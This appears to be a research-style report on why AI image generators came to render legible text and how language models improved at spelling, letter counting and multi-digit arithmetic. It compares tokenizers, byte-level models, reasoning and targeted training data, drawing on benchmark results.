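In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, built into its language model GPT-4o and later sold to developers as gpt-image-1. Willison (2026) quotes the data scientist Max Woolf's explanation that the model produces image tokens one after another, as ChatGPT produces words, and then decodes them into a picture. Stable Diffusion and similar models instead start from noise and refine the whole picture at once.

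The two designs use a prompt differently. A separate encoder such as T5 converts the prompt once into a fixed set of vectors, so the image network can't use anything those vectors leave out. When a language model generates the image itself, each new image token can depend on the whole prompt, the image so far and everything the model has learned from text. Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba, falls between the two. It has a separate image network, but its encoder is a 7-billion-parameter language model that can also process images.

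PaLM and Llama 3 learned to spell most words from ordinary text despite being character-blind, so replacing an image generator's T5 encoder with a newer large language model could add spelling knowledge without character-level input. If the newer model was also trained on images, it has probably seen many words paired with images of those words in written form. Glyph-ByT5 deliberately used similar pairs in training.

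But knowing how to spell a word when asked is different from including its letters in the vectors sent to an image network. Several generators show that a language model is not enough:

- Lumina-Image 2.0 uses Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B as its encoder, according to *oboro* (2025). On OneIG-Bench it matched prompts slightly better than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, yet it scored only 0.106 for text.
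- Janus-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek, generates images as tokens with a language model. It scored 0.001 for text on the same test.
- Google's Nano Banana also works token by token. In November 2025 Woolf asked it to spell out a long passage in refrigerator magnets, and the picture contained strings such as "brettahek" and "draginsns".

Generating images as tokens doesn't by itself explain GPT-4o's success, because Parti also did this in 2022 and its lettering was unreliable. On LongText-Bench, a test of longer passages, Janus-Pro scored 0.019 and X-Omni scored 0.900, although both generate images as tokens. X-Omni's developers also created the test.

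The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* shows that GPT-4o's generator did well on English tests, scoring 0.956 on LongText-Bench and getting 86 percent of words correct on CVTG-2K, whose prompts ask for two to five separate pieces of English text. These results are for the "high" quality setting, which uses more computation per picture than lower settings. When Willison tried a smaller OpenAI model, a low-quality picture used 272 tokens, while most of his others, at the default high setting, used 4,000 to 6,000. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size or its image generator's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the design and how much from scale or training pictures.

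### Qwen-Image's published recipe

Qwen-Image, released in August 2025, was described in much more detail. Its language-model encoder was frozen and read ordinary tokens, with no byte-level encoder alongside it. The image network was also larger, with 20 billion parameters compared with 8 billion in Stable Diffusion 3, but many of the other changes concerned text specifically.

The developers had a model caption the training pictures and copy out any visible text in quotation marks. They trained first on pictures without text, then on short texts and finally on whole paragraphs. About 5 percent of the training set was synthetic. Ordinary rendering software placed text on plain backgrounds, on objects in realistic scenes and in templates such as slides, so the spelling was correct.

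They also used documents, slides and posters to retrain the component that expands the compressed image into pixels. On pictures of text, its reconstruction score rose from 26.8 to 36.6 decibels, which means the squared pixel error fell to about a tenth of its previous level. On ordinary pictures the score rose by only 2.1 decibels, which means the error fell by roughly 40 percent. An outsider who followed only general image quality could easily have missed this component's improvement on text.

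The finished Qwen-Image model wrote 83 percent of words correctly on the CVTG-2K benchmark. Its accuracy fell only from 84 to 82 percent as the number of text areas in an image rose from two to five, while that of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large fell from 73 to 59 percent. Some of Qwen-Image's progress therefore came from better layout of multiple texts, a problem that the byte-level encoder had not solved in 2022.

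Comparing English and Chinese helps separate general ability from training on particular characters. GPT-4o's generator and Qwen-Image scored almost the same on long English passages, 0.956 and 0.943, but scored 0.619 and 0.946 on long Chinese passages. More training on Chinese writing would produce that pattern, but a general advantage in language or drawing would not.

Qwen-Image's errors on single characters also suggest that training data affects legibility. The developers tested it on 8,105 Chinese characters, which an official list of standard characters divides into three tiers. It drew 97 percent of the first tier correctly, 41 percent of the second and 6 percent of the third. The encoder and image network were the same throughout, so the most likely explanation is that the model had seen the later tiers' characters less often. Chinese characters can't be assembled from a short alphabet,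 so the network has to learn thousands of shapes from pictures. Synthetic text was meant to supply the rare characters, but it evidently didn't include enough examples from the third tier.

This is good evidence that training pictures matter for Chinese. For English, it is unclear how much Qwen-Image's encoder contributes, because the published scores compare complete systems. Retraining the same image network on the same pictures, first with T5 and then with ByT5, would settle the question, but it would be expensive with 20 billion parameters.

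### ChatGPT Images 2.0 and the models of late 2026

By December 2025, Willison considered OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro usable for text-heavy graphics, though GPT Image 1.5 still dropped letters in his test infographic, turning "including" into "inc uding". OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the improvement since gpt-image-1 to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-5. In one widely shared picture of a horse riding an astronaut on a pelican, the model added a correctly spelled road sign, "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", that the prompt hadn't asked for.

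Altman's comparison is hard to check against spelling scores. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) tested scientific illustrations and scored GPT Image 2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, at 0.664 for following instructions, compared with 0.598 for GPT Image 1.5. That is a moderate improvement on a test where correct labels are only part of the task. The unrequested sign is a striking example, but when the prompt doesn't specify the wording, the model can produce words it already spells well.

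ChatGPT Images 2.5 followed in September. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's stated improvements as faster responses, better instruction-following over several turns and more faithful treatment of people in reference photos. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 can generate and edit your AI slop poster* (Gangwar, 2026) adds more natural lighting and textures. None of these changes points to a new encoder or tokenizer.

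*GenOlympiad* (2026), a deliberately difficult test from October, ranked Nano Banana Pro first among commercial models at rendering text, although the model was almost a year old. GPT-Image-2.5 was about level overall with Google's Nano Banana 2 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro. Small, fast models still made basic mistakes. In June 2026, Nano Banana 2 Lite spelled "Forest Festival" as both "FOREE'S FESTIVAL" and "FOREST FIVAL" in one picture.

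*GenOlympiad* also tested GPT-Image-2.5, unchanged, with a language model rewriting each prompt first. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the rewriter, the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 percent of its maximum, with some of the largest gains in text. With PromptEnhancer-32B, a model designed for rewriting prompts, the overall score hardly changed. So in late 2026, some apparent failures to draw text were failures to work out what to write or how to arrange it, and a strong language model could fix them without changes to the image network.

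Alibaba built this step into its next model. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a rewriter trained to turn short requests into detailed ones. One example prompt asks for an ink painting with the full text of a classical poem but gives only the title. A language model can fill in the words before the image is generated.

Qwen-Image-2.0 also shows that image compression can stop being the bottleneck for legible text. Its developers compressed images more heavily to save computation, which lowered the reconstruction score on text from 36.6 to 32.8 decibels. But they report clearer lettering than in earlier systems and support for prompts of up to 1,000 tokens. They say current models are still unreliable on very long text, with distorted or missing characters and collapsing layouts becoming more common as the text grows.

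The rendering of short English text has improved much less since 2025. The open model *LLaDA-Image* (2026) wrote 87.5 percent of words correctly on CVTG-2K in September 2026, the second-best result in its comparison. GPT-4o's generator had reached 86 percent a year and a half earlier.

### Did products adopt the character-aware fix?

The table lists the main systems. Only figures from the same test can be compared, which here means the CVTG-2K figures with one another and the two figures for words in designs with each other. A dash means the comparisons above include no text score for that system. The order of two models can also reverse from one shared test to another. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large beat Seedream 3.0 on CVTG-2K, by 65 to 59 percent, but scored lower on OneIG-Bench, at 0.629 to 0.865.

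| System | Date | Text encoder | Other known changes | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 2023 | T5 (character-blind) | Model-written captions | 16–23% of words in designs |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | March 2024 | Two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL (character-blind) | New captions, milder compression, new image network, larger size | 65% on CVTG-2K (version 3.5 Large) |
| Stable Diffusion XL with Glyph-ByT5 | March 2024 | CLIP and a byte-level encoder (character-aware) | Training on pictures of letters, text boxes | 83–93% of words in designs |
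| Seedream 2.0 | March 2025 | Language model and ByT5 (character-aware) | Captions describing fonts and positions | – |
| GPT-4o image generation | March 2025 | Built into GPT-4o | Image tokens; size and data undisclosed | 86% on CVTG-2K |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 7-billion-parameter language model (character-blind) | Copied-out text in captions, synthetic text, retrained image decoder, larger size | 83% on CVTG-2K |
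| Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | Part of Gemini 3 Pro; details undisclosed | Undisclosed | Best commercial model for text on *GenOlympiad* |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | April 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | – |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | September 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | – |

Seedream 2.0 and LongCat-Image have direct access to letters, but legible text didn't depend on it. Qwen-Image lacks that access and still came within three points of GPT-4o's image generator on CVTG-2K. A forecaster in 2022 would have been right to treat character-aware encoders, which provide this access, as one sufficient remedy, but wrong to expect text to stay garbled until products adopted them.

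The most consistent change among systems with published designs was in the training data. DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 3, Seedream 2.0 and Qwen-Image all used captions written by models, and Glyph-ByT5 and Qwen-Image used many synthetic images of text. Larger language models probably helped too, but they were unlikely to be enough without suitable training images, since Lumina-Image 2.0 and Janus-Pro rendered text poorly.

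For OpenAI's and Google's latest generators, the evidence doesn't favour either text encoding or training data as the explanation for legible text. Users would see the same correctly spelled poster whether a company added a byte-level encoder, split quoted words into letters or trained on millions of synthetic signs. GPT-4o's move to image tokens was a known design change, so outsiders could have tried to forecast better lettering from it. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, they had no known design change to work from and could only observe the lettering in its images.

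## Did language models learn to spell through new tokenization or by other routes?

Leading language models used to answer that "strawberry" contains two r's. By November 2025 they answered correctly when asked directly, although they still processed text in multi-letter tokens. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes other than tokenization, such as step-by-step reasoning and extra training on letters. Experiments with byte-level models give some idea of how much a new tokenizer could have added.

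### The standard explanation of the strawberry problem

The usual explanation for language models' spelling errors is that the tokenizer hides the letters, so the model has to recall spellings from its training. Ordinary text offers little help. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) point out that people rarely write down which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them. They compare spelling to common-sense facts that are too obvious to mention.

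Counting letters takes more than spelling, though. The model has to recall the letters, pick out the ones it is counting and add them up, and the tokenizer directly interferes only with the recall. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) reproduces an answer in which a conventional model correctly wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, reported seeing one R, and then gave the total as two. The tokenizer was no longer hiding the letters, because the hyphens had separated them. The paper attributes the error to a mixture of tokenization and imperfect reasoning habits. This is a single answer, but it shows that a model can miscount letters even after spelling the word correctly.

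Researchers disagree about how much of models' trouble with spelling is due to tokenization. *StringLLM* (2024) attributes models' basic lack of understanding of strings to it. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested models on 500 words with questions such as whether "raw" is part of "strawberry". *CharBench* lists that paper among the studies that found tokenization insignificant.

### How much does tokenization explain?

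*CharBench* uses 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a large text collection. Its four tasks are counting a given letter, counting the different letters in a word, and finding the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. Seven models had to reply with only a number, so they couldn't reason in writing. Counting a given letter, as in the well-known question about the r's in "strawberry", was the easiest task. The models were right 77 percent of the time on average at that task, but only 32 percent at finding a letter's last occurrence.

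The developers then checked which properties of a word correlated with correct answers. The table gives the correlations for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the seven models. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation that the property accounts for.

| Task | Word length | Size of the correct answer | Number of tokens in the word | Length of the token holding the letter |
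|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | −0.10 | −0.34 | 0.01 | – |
| Count different letters | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.11 | – |
| Find first occurrence | −0.14 | −0.17 | 0.06 | −0.25 |
| Find last occurrence | −0.18 | −0.13 | 0.02 | −0.26 |

When GPT-4o counted a given letter in a word, the number of tokens in the word made almost no difference. The number of times the letter occurred mattered more, so a word with three r's was harder than a word with one. Tokenization had a clearer effect when GPT-4o had to find a letter's position. It did worse if the letter was inside a long token, but token length accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation.

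These results don't show that tokenization is harmless. All seven models use byte-pair encoding, so the study compares words that a tokenizer splits in different ways and never compares tokens with letters. Splitting "strawberry" into three tokens hides its spelling almost as well as keeping it as one. The number of tokens could therefore have a near-zero correlation with errors even if tokenization caused most of them.

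A better test gives the same model some text in long tokens and some in short ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, did this with CUTE, a 2024 set of tests in which a model spells words and edits them letter by letter. In one question, the model must add an "l" after every "t" in "little". CUTE uses mostly common words that are single tokens, so it is especially hard for a model that can't see their letters. Some questions instead use random strings such as "bdj", which a tokenizer has to break into short pieces because they are not in its vocabulary.

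Wang and colleagues trained pairs of models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters, in which one model read tokens and the other read bytes. They then gave both models the same further training, including CUTE-style exercises. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the largest pair.

| Task | Token model, real words | Token model, random strings | Byte model, real words |
|---|---|---|---|
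| Spell out | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Delete a letter | 41.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Insert a letter | 31.5 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| Swap two letters | 18.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 |

The token model could carry out all four operations on random strings, but it failed on real words, which it received as longer tokens. Habit could explain part of the difference, because a model that has seen "little" thousands of times may write "little" when it is supposed to write "litltlle". But the byte models had also learned from ordinary text, and they made almost no mistakes on real words.

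A comparison between languages supports this. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) discusses earlier results from EXECUTE, a multilingual version of CUTE. Ordinary token-based models scored close to 100 percent in Amharic despite seeing almost no Amharic in training. Their tokenizers typically contain no merged tokens for the Amharic script, so the models receive it as single bytes.

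The standard explanation is therefore largely right about editing words and finding letters in them. It explains counting errors less well, some of which come from adding up. A forecaster who relied on it would have rightly expected a large gain from a byte-level model, but would have had no reason to think such a model was the only way to get one.

### Why spelling can arrive late and suddenly

Cosma and colleagues studied in isolation how a model learns the letters in its tokens. They created vocabularies of 256 to 32,768 random "words", made each word a single token, and kept all the words in a vocabulary the same length. They trained small models from scratch on 19 tasks using sentences of 16 such words. Seven tasks, such as reversing the order of the words, dealt with whole words. The other 12, such as removing every "r", required knowledge of letters.

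The models learned the word tasks easily. On the letter tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for much of training and then rose quickly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the words were longer.

Part of this suddenness comes from the scoring, which gave credit only when the whole output was right. Cosma and colleagues reply that in other researchers' earlier work, more gradual measures turned upwards at the same point in training. They also treat the rise as starting when accuracy passes 0.5 percent, so their figures show when a skill begins to appear, not when a model has mastered it.

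The proposed explanation for the timing borrows from percolation theory, the mathematics of how scattered connections join into a network. It can be pictured as a column of tokens beside a column of letters, with a line added between a token and a letter each time the model learns that the token contains that letter. At first the lines form small, separate groups. Past a critical number of lines, the groups quickly merge into one connected network. According to this explanation, the model then stops relying on individual memorized facts and begins to generalize, so its accuracy jumps even though it has been adding lines at a steady rate.

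The theory also predicts that the delay grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary should make the skill take about 1.41 times as long to appear. When Cosma and colleagues rescaled their training curves by this rule, the points where the skill began to appear lined up.

The results for larger models also fit the rule. Doubling the vocabulary from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens moved the starting point from 180,000 to 260,000 training steps (1.44 times later) for a model with 45 million parameters, and from 81,000 to 110,000 steps (1.36 times later) for a model with 150 million. This is good support for the rule in an artificial setting, but the rule may not hold for real vocabularies, which contain words of different lengths and very different frequencies.

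Cosma and colleagues also tested a design that keeps the tokens but adds a one-layer network to process the letters inside each one. The main model can use this network's output at every layer. The added network has about 1 million parameters, compared with 10 million in the smallest main model. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the smallest model showed no letter skills after 750,000 steps without the added network, but they appeared after 77,000 steps with it. Enlarging the plain model to 150 million parameters worked nearly as well, with the skills appearing after 81,000 steps.

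In this experiment, 1 million well-placed parameters were about as effective as 140 million general ones. This matches the results from 2022, when PaLM learned to spell through size alone and ByT5 did so with far fewer parameters by taking bytes as input.

The model with the addition still did better on Wikipedia sentences split by the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers, where the plain model never learned the letter tasks. However, the plain model had only 10 million parameters, and much larger models with similar tokenizers do learn to spell.

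### Reasoning step by step

Reasoning was the most important way models learned to spell without a new tokenizer. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and other developers followed. These models can spell a word out before they answer.

In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) measured how much this helps on ten practical tasks, including decoding ciphers, converting DNA sequences, masking the digits of a phone number and reading maps made of text characters. They kept the logic simple so that most errors would come from misreading characters. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on four kinds of task. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 answer directly, and the other models reason first. OpenAI's o4-mini appears twice because users can set how much it reasons.

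| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | o4-mini (low) | o4-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a text from a log of keystrokes | 0 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 95 | 98 |
| Convert biological sequences | 77 | 85 | 32 | 97 | 86 | 98 |
| Restore text with swapped characters | 70 | 77 | 79 | 91 | 20 | 47 |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 30 | 43 | 25 | 40 | 14 | 38 |

On the keystroke task, both the DeepSeek and the OpenAI models went abruptly from complete failure to near-perfect accuracy. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in many ways besides reasoning, so reasoning may not explain the OpenAI gain. But Hou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 split tokens into single characters in its written reasoning, which is how we would expect reasoning to get around the tokenizer.

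Reasoning used many more tokens. On the keystroke tasks, DeepSeek-V3 wrote an average of 21 tokens and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2,102. On the ciphers, o4-mini used about 3,400 tokens at its low reasoning setting and 24,000 at its high one. A byte-level model also processes longer sequences than a token-based model, but only about four times as long.

Hou and colleagues report that accuracy rose and then fell as models reasoned for longer. The table doesn't show this drop, since o4-mini did better on every task at its high reasoning setting, so it must occur with longer reasoning or in other models. Small models gained little from reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 23,000 tokens on the cipher tasks and got none exactly right.

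Forecasting this gain from design changes would have been possible but difficult. A forecaster would have had to know that models would soon write long intermediate steps, and to notice that these steps remove an obstacle to some skills, including spelling. They would not have needed to know about a new tokenizer.

### Extra training on letters

Developers can also teach letter skills directly. *StringLLM* describes further training for three open models on tasks such as editing and searching strings. The table averages their accuracy over three kinds of string: text in many languages, random characters, and hashes, the meaningless codes computers use to identify files.

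| Model | Before (percent) | After (percent) | Change on general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 41 | 80 | −0.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 26 | 83 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 77 | +0.5 |

All three models went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding with the same tokenizer and number of parameters. Their scores on three general tests barely changed.

These figures come from a setting where models answer by writing short programs. A program works on characters directly, so the models have to copy the string correctly and choose the right commands, but they can do both without having learned how their tokens are spelled. The training may therefore have improved their programming more than their spelling. GPT-4o's gain from practice at counting r's is better evidence that training can teach a model which letters its tokens contain.

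Training data can also improve models' answers to one famous question without improving the skill behind it. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that the leading models correctly answered how many r's are in "strawberry" but still failed on slight variations of the question. Adding an extra "r" to the word and a distracting remark in brackets misled Google's Gemini. In tests that included ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5, misspelled and invented words also caused errors.

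Rabe and colleagues suspect that developers trained recent models on the question explicitly, and present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence. Models could also have picked up the answer from ordinary web pages, because the question had been a popular joke for more than a year by then. A correct answer to such a well-known question is weak evidence of the skill. Rabe and colleagues chose their examples of failures from a few attempts to trip the models up, so the examples don't show how often models get variations of the question wrong.

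Another option is to vary how the tokenizer splits words during training, so that the model trains on several splits of each word. Hou and colleagues mention two such methods, one from 2020. It is not publicly known whether the leading developers use either.

### Converting a model to bytes

In December 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities tested the tokenizer route on a modern model. They converted Olmo 3 7B, an open model that reads tokens, into Bolmo, which reads and writes bytes (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, *Bolmo*, 2025).

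In Bolmo, a small network reads the bytes and groups them into patches about as long as Olmo 3's tokens. The large network, inherited from Olmo 3, processes one vector per patch, and another small network turns its output back into bytes. Most of the computation therefore still happens on multi-letter units, which keeps the model fast.

The researchers did the conversion in two stages. They first froze the large network and trained the new parts to imitate Olmo 3's original input and output, using 9.8 billion tokens of text. They then trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens. They say the conversion took less than 1 percent of the resources of a typical initial training run.

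Bolmo scored 78.6 percent on CUTE, compared with 56.9 percent for Olmo 3. The gain may not come entirely from reading bytes, because Bolmo's training text also contained exercises in spelling words, reversing them and swapping, deleting or substituting their letters. The exercises made up only about 0.04 percent of the text and used 150,000 English words, none of which appear in CUTE.

In an appendix to the paper, the researchers show how much the exercises mattered by training Olmo 3 further on the same text while keeping its tokenizer.

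| Model | CUTE | EXECUTE | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 56.9 | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B with the same further training | 72.9 | 69.2 | 49.8 |
| Bolmo 7B | 78.6 | 71.6 | 48.9 |

On CUTE, 16.0 points of the 21.7-point gain came with the training text and only 5.7 with the conversion to bytes. On EXECUTE, the conversion added 2.4 of the 16.5 points. These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of bytes, because the first stage of the conversion trained Bolmo on about a quarter more text, including more of the exercises.

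Minixhofer and colleagues don't give a score for Bolmo without the exercises, but they say that byte-level models did not otherwise pick up letter knowledge during such short training. This suggests that access to letters makes practice more effective but doesn't replace it. Three other byte-level models of similar size, all trained from scratch, scored between 50.8 and 54.2 on CUTE, below the original Olmo 3. Minixhofer and colleagues think Olmo 3 had probably made up for its tokenizer by training on much more text.

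The table also shows that the conversion itself did little harm to other abilities. Bolmo's mathematics score was 6.4 points below Olmo 3's, but the further training alone accounted for 5.5 of those points.

A forecaster who knew only that a developer was about to convert a model to bytes would have correctly predicted a gain on CUTE but mostly misjudged its cause. Almost three quarters of the gain came from the exercises, which were a tiny part of the training text and would have been easy to overlook in an announcement.

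### Why some byte models still fail

Bolmo still got about a fifth of the CUTE questions wrong, even though its input included every letter. Edman and Fraser suspected that the patches caused these errors. When a model combines the letters of a word into one vector, most of its layers again can't access the letters separately.

To test this, they trained small models that differed in which layers worked on bytes and which on whole words. They then gave each model letter exercises, either alone or as 1 percent of a larger body of ordinary text. The table shows CUTE scores for models with 24 layers and roughly 400 million parameters.

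| Design | Exercises alone | Exercises as 1 percent of the text | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers work on bytes | 97.5 | 55.8 | 1.0 |
| 18 word layers, alternating with byte layers | 91.8 | 44.3 | 2.0 |
| 18 word layers in one block, as in Bolmo | 92.0 | 17.8 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary tokens | 46.4 | 33.1 | 3.2 |

With exercises alone, every byte-level design in the table did about twice as well as the ordinary token model. Under the more realistic condition, the design closest to Bolmo fell to 17.8 percent, well below the token model. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a model will spell better because it reads bytes, since pooling can cancel the benefit.

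Experiments with smaller, 12-layer models helped to locate the problem. In each layer, attention lets each position in the text draw on information from other positions, and a feed-forward part then processes each position separately. With 10 of the 12 layers working on words, the model scored zero after training on exercises alone. Giving those 10 layers byte-level attention raised the score to 64.0 percent, while a byte-level feed-forward part raised it only to 1.4 percent. Letter tasks therefore seem to require a model to compare individual letters throughout its layers.

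These models trained on at most 4 billion words, so their exact scores are weak evidence about commercial systems. Also, Bolmo shows that a large model with patches can beat a token model when both receive the same exercises. But the finding from the smaller training runs fits the results of Wang and colleagues, whose byte models had no patches. After training on CUTE-style exercises, the byte models scored over 99 percent at every size, while the token models rose from 70 percent at 200 million parameters to 81 percent at 3 billion.

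The byte models had two advantages in that comparison. They processed about four times as many units for the same text, so they did more computation. They also used a different training method at the start and had extra embeddings for groups of letters. Neither advantage is likely to explain the whole difference, because the token models did much better on random strings than on words.

### Frontier models and the move to bytes

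Published scores lag behind model releases. GPT-5 was the newest OpenAI model that Hou and colleagues tested, and OpenAI has since replaced it several times, so its scores are best read as a rough minimum for the frontier in late 2026. GPT-5 was nearly perfect at tracking keystrokes, converting biological sequences and masking private numbers. It got only 40 percent of the cipher answers exactly right, but its answers were on average 96 percent similar to the correct ones, so most of the remaining failures were probably small slips in long outputs. Models that have to answer immediately are likely to do worse, as o4-mini did at its low setting.

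Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still used multi-letter tokens. No leading laboratory has announced a switch to bytes since then. Willison's token counts suggest that OpenAI used the same tokenizer from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6. The main byte-level models that Edman and Fraser discuss, Bolmo and the Byte Latent Transformer, are research models. However, developers don't always disclose their designs, so one could have switched without announcing it.

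Computing cost is a likely reason for staying with tokens. The byte models of Wang and colleagues predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but the token models were better when both had the same amount of training computation, throughout the range they tested. Edman and Fraser's token model also generated text 3.6 times as fast as the pure byte-level one. A company would need to value spelling very highly to accept the extra computing cost, especially when its reasoning models can already spell out a word on the rare occasions when a user needs it.

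Minixhofer and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that a team building a byte-level model from scratch can't easily keep up with the constant improvements in training data and methods for token-based models. Converting a finished token-based model avoids most of that work, so the barrier is lower than it was before Bolmo.

Developers could also keep their tokenizer and add spelling information to the embeddings. Rabe and colleagues estimate that their version of this reaches the same prediction error with about 8 percent less training computation, so it could be worth using even for developers who don't care about counting letters. They tested it only on models of up to about 800 million parameters, and for now a developer would have to train a new model from scratch to use it. They also warn that very few of the design changes researchers propose end up in modern language models.

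## In which other skills has a design change produced a sharp gain?

Small design changes have also produced sharp gains in arithmetic, keeping track of things that change, and exact copying. The arithmetic gains were harder to predict, because researchers found the obstacle only by studying models' mistakes. For tracking and copying, researchers could prove that certain designs must fail on long enough inputs, however they were trained.

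### Where to cut a number

The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits. It splits longer numbers into groups of three starting from the left, whereas people place commas in large numbers starting from the right. The table shows both ways of splitting 1234567 + 89.

| Cut | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 123 · 456 · 7 | 89 | 123 · 465 · 6 |
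| From the right | 1 · 234 · 567 | 89 | 1 · 234 · 656 |

If digits are grouped in threes from the right, the model can add 89 to 1,234,567 by adding 567 and 89 and copying the other tokens. If they are grouped from the left, the last token is "7", which holds only the ones, so the model has to split 89. It adds 9 to 7, gets 6 and carries 1, then adds 8 + 1 to the token "456", which stands for 456 tens. It also has to write the resulting 465 before the 6. Grouping from the left also makes a token's value depend on the length of the number. A leading "123" means 123 ten-thousands in a seven-digit number and 123 hundred-thousands in an eight-digit one.

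*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) measured the effect without retraining any model. Adding commas to the numbers in the prompt made the tokenizer group digits from the right. The test had 90 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, and each question followed eight worked examples. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 percent, and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well as commas, but separators that kept the left-to-right groups did not help. The gain therefore came from the grouping, not from familiar formatting or the computation added by extra tokens.

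On a larger set of 1,300 sums, with digits grouped from the left, GPT-3.5 was right about 94 percent of the time when the answer was no longer than the longer of the two numbers, but only 8.25 percent of the time when the answer had an extra digit. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, for example, the two numbers are split into 830 · 208 · 0 and 352 · 945 · 6, but the answer is split into 118 · 315 · 36, so its groups don't line up with theirs. In 91 percent of such sums, the model got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

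With digits grouped from the right, GPT-3.5 made only 25 mistakes in 1,300 sums, so it must have correctly answered at least 93 percent of the sums whose answer has more digits than either number being added. The gain on those sums was abrupt. However, someone reasoning from place values alone would also have predicted errors on sums that GPT-3.5 mostly got right. For example, when digits are grouped from the left, the groups in 1234567 + 89 don't line up, but GPT-3.5 mostly got sums like this right when the answer had no extra digit.

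Scale narrowed the accuracy gap between the two ways of splitting numbers into tokens but did not close it. The gap shrank in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presumed to be a smaller model.

Single-digit tokens avoid the misalignment. They also make each step easier, as *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains. For 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens has to produce "578" in one pass, while a model with single-digit tokens only has to produce "5" and can leave the rest for later passes. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models consistently did better at arithmetic with single-digit tokens.

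Developers nevertheless tokenize numbers differently. Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models split numbers into single digits, but newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models use tokens of up to three digits. Singh and Strouse suggest that longer tokens let a model learn from more numerical data in the same number of training tokens. A forecaster who expected every developer to settle on the best tokenizer for arithmetic would have been wrong about Llama.

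### Position codes for long sums

Even when each digit is its own token, a model has to match the digits that belong in the same column. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, take in all tokens at once, so developers usually add a code for each token's position. Ordinary codes number tokens from the start of the text, so the code for the second number's ones digit depends on the length of the first number.

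McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, suspected that lining up the digits was harder for a transformer than adding them. Their "Abacus" codes mark each digit's position, restarting the count at each number. The team also wrote every number backwards, as earlier researchers had done, so that the ones digit comes first and the model can carry as it goes. So in 1234567 + 89, the 7 and the 9 both get code 1, and the 6 and the 8 both get code 2.

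The codes also had to work for numbers longer than any in the training data. During training, the count therefore started at a random value between 1 and 100, so the model was trained on codes up to about 120 even though no training number had more than 20 digits. In testing, the count always started at 1.

An ordinary transformer with Abacus codes solved 92.9 percent of sums that were longer than its training examples, with numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy reached 99.1 percent when the researchers also made the model run the same layers repeatedly and fed the original problem back in each time. The best models could add 120-digit numbers, which were six times as long as those in training. The previous record was two and a half times the training length. Each model trained for one day on a single graphics processor.

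An answer with even one wrong digit counted as wrong, so the gain may look more sudden than it was, as in spelling tests that require every letter to be right. The models also learned only sums, so the result doesn't show how much the codes would help a general language model.

### Other routes to better arithmetic

As with spelling, models could do better at arithmetic without a new tokenizer. When Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 numbers without commas and prompted it to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question included the commas. A reasoning model can take such a step without being prompted.

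Models can avoid most of the difficulty by using calculators and other tools. McLeish and colleagues noted in 2024 that even strong commercial models struggled with 100-digit sums unless they could run code. Running code can make a model's sums accurate without making the model itself better at adding.

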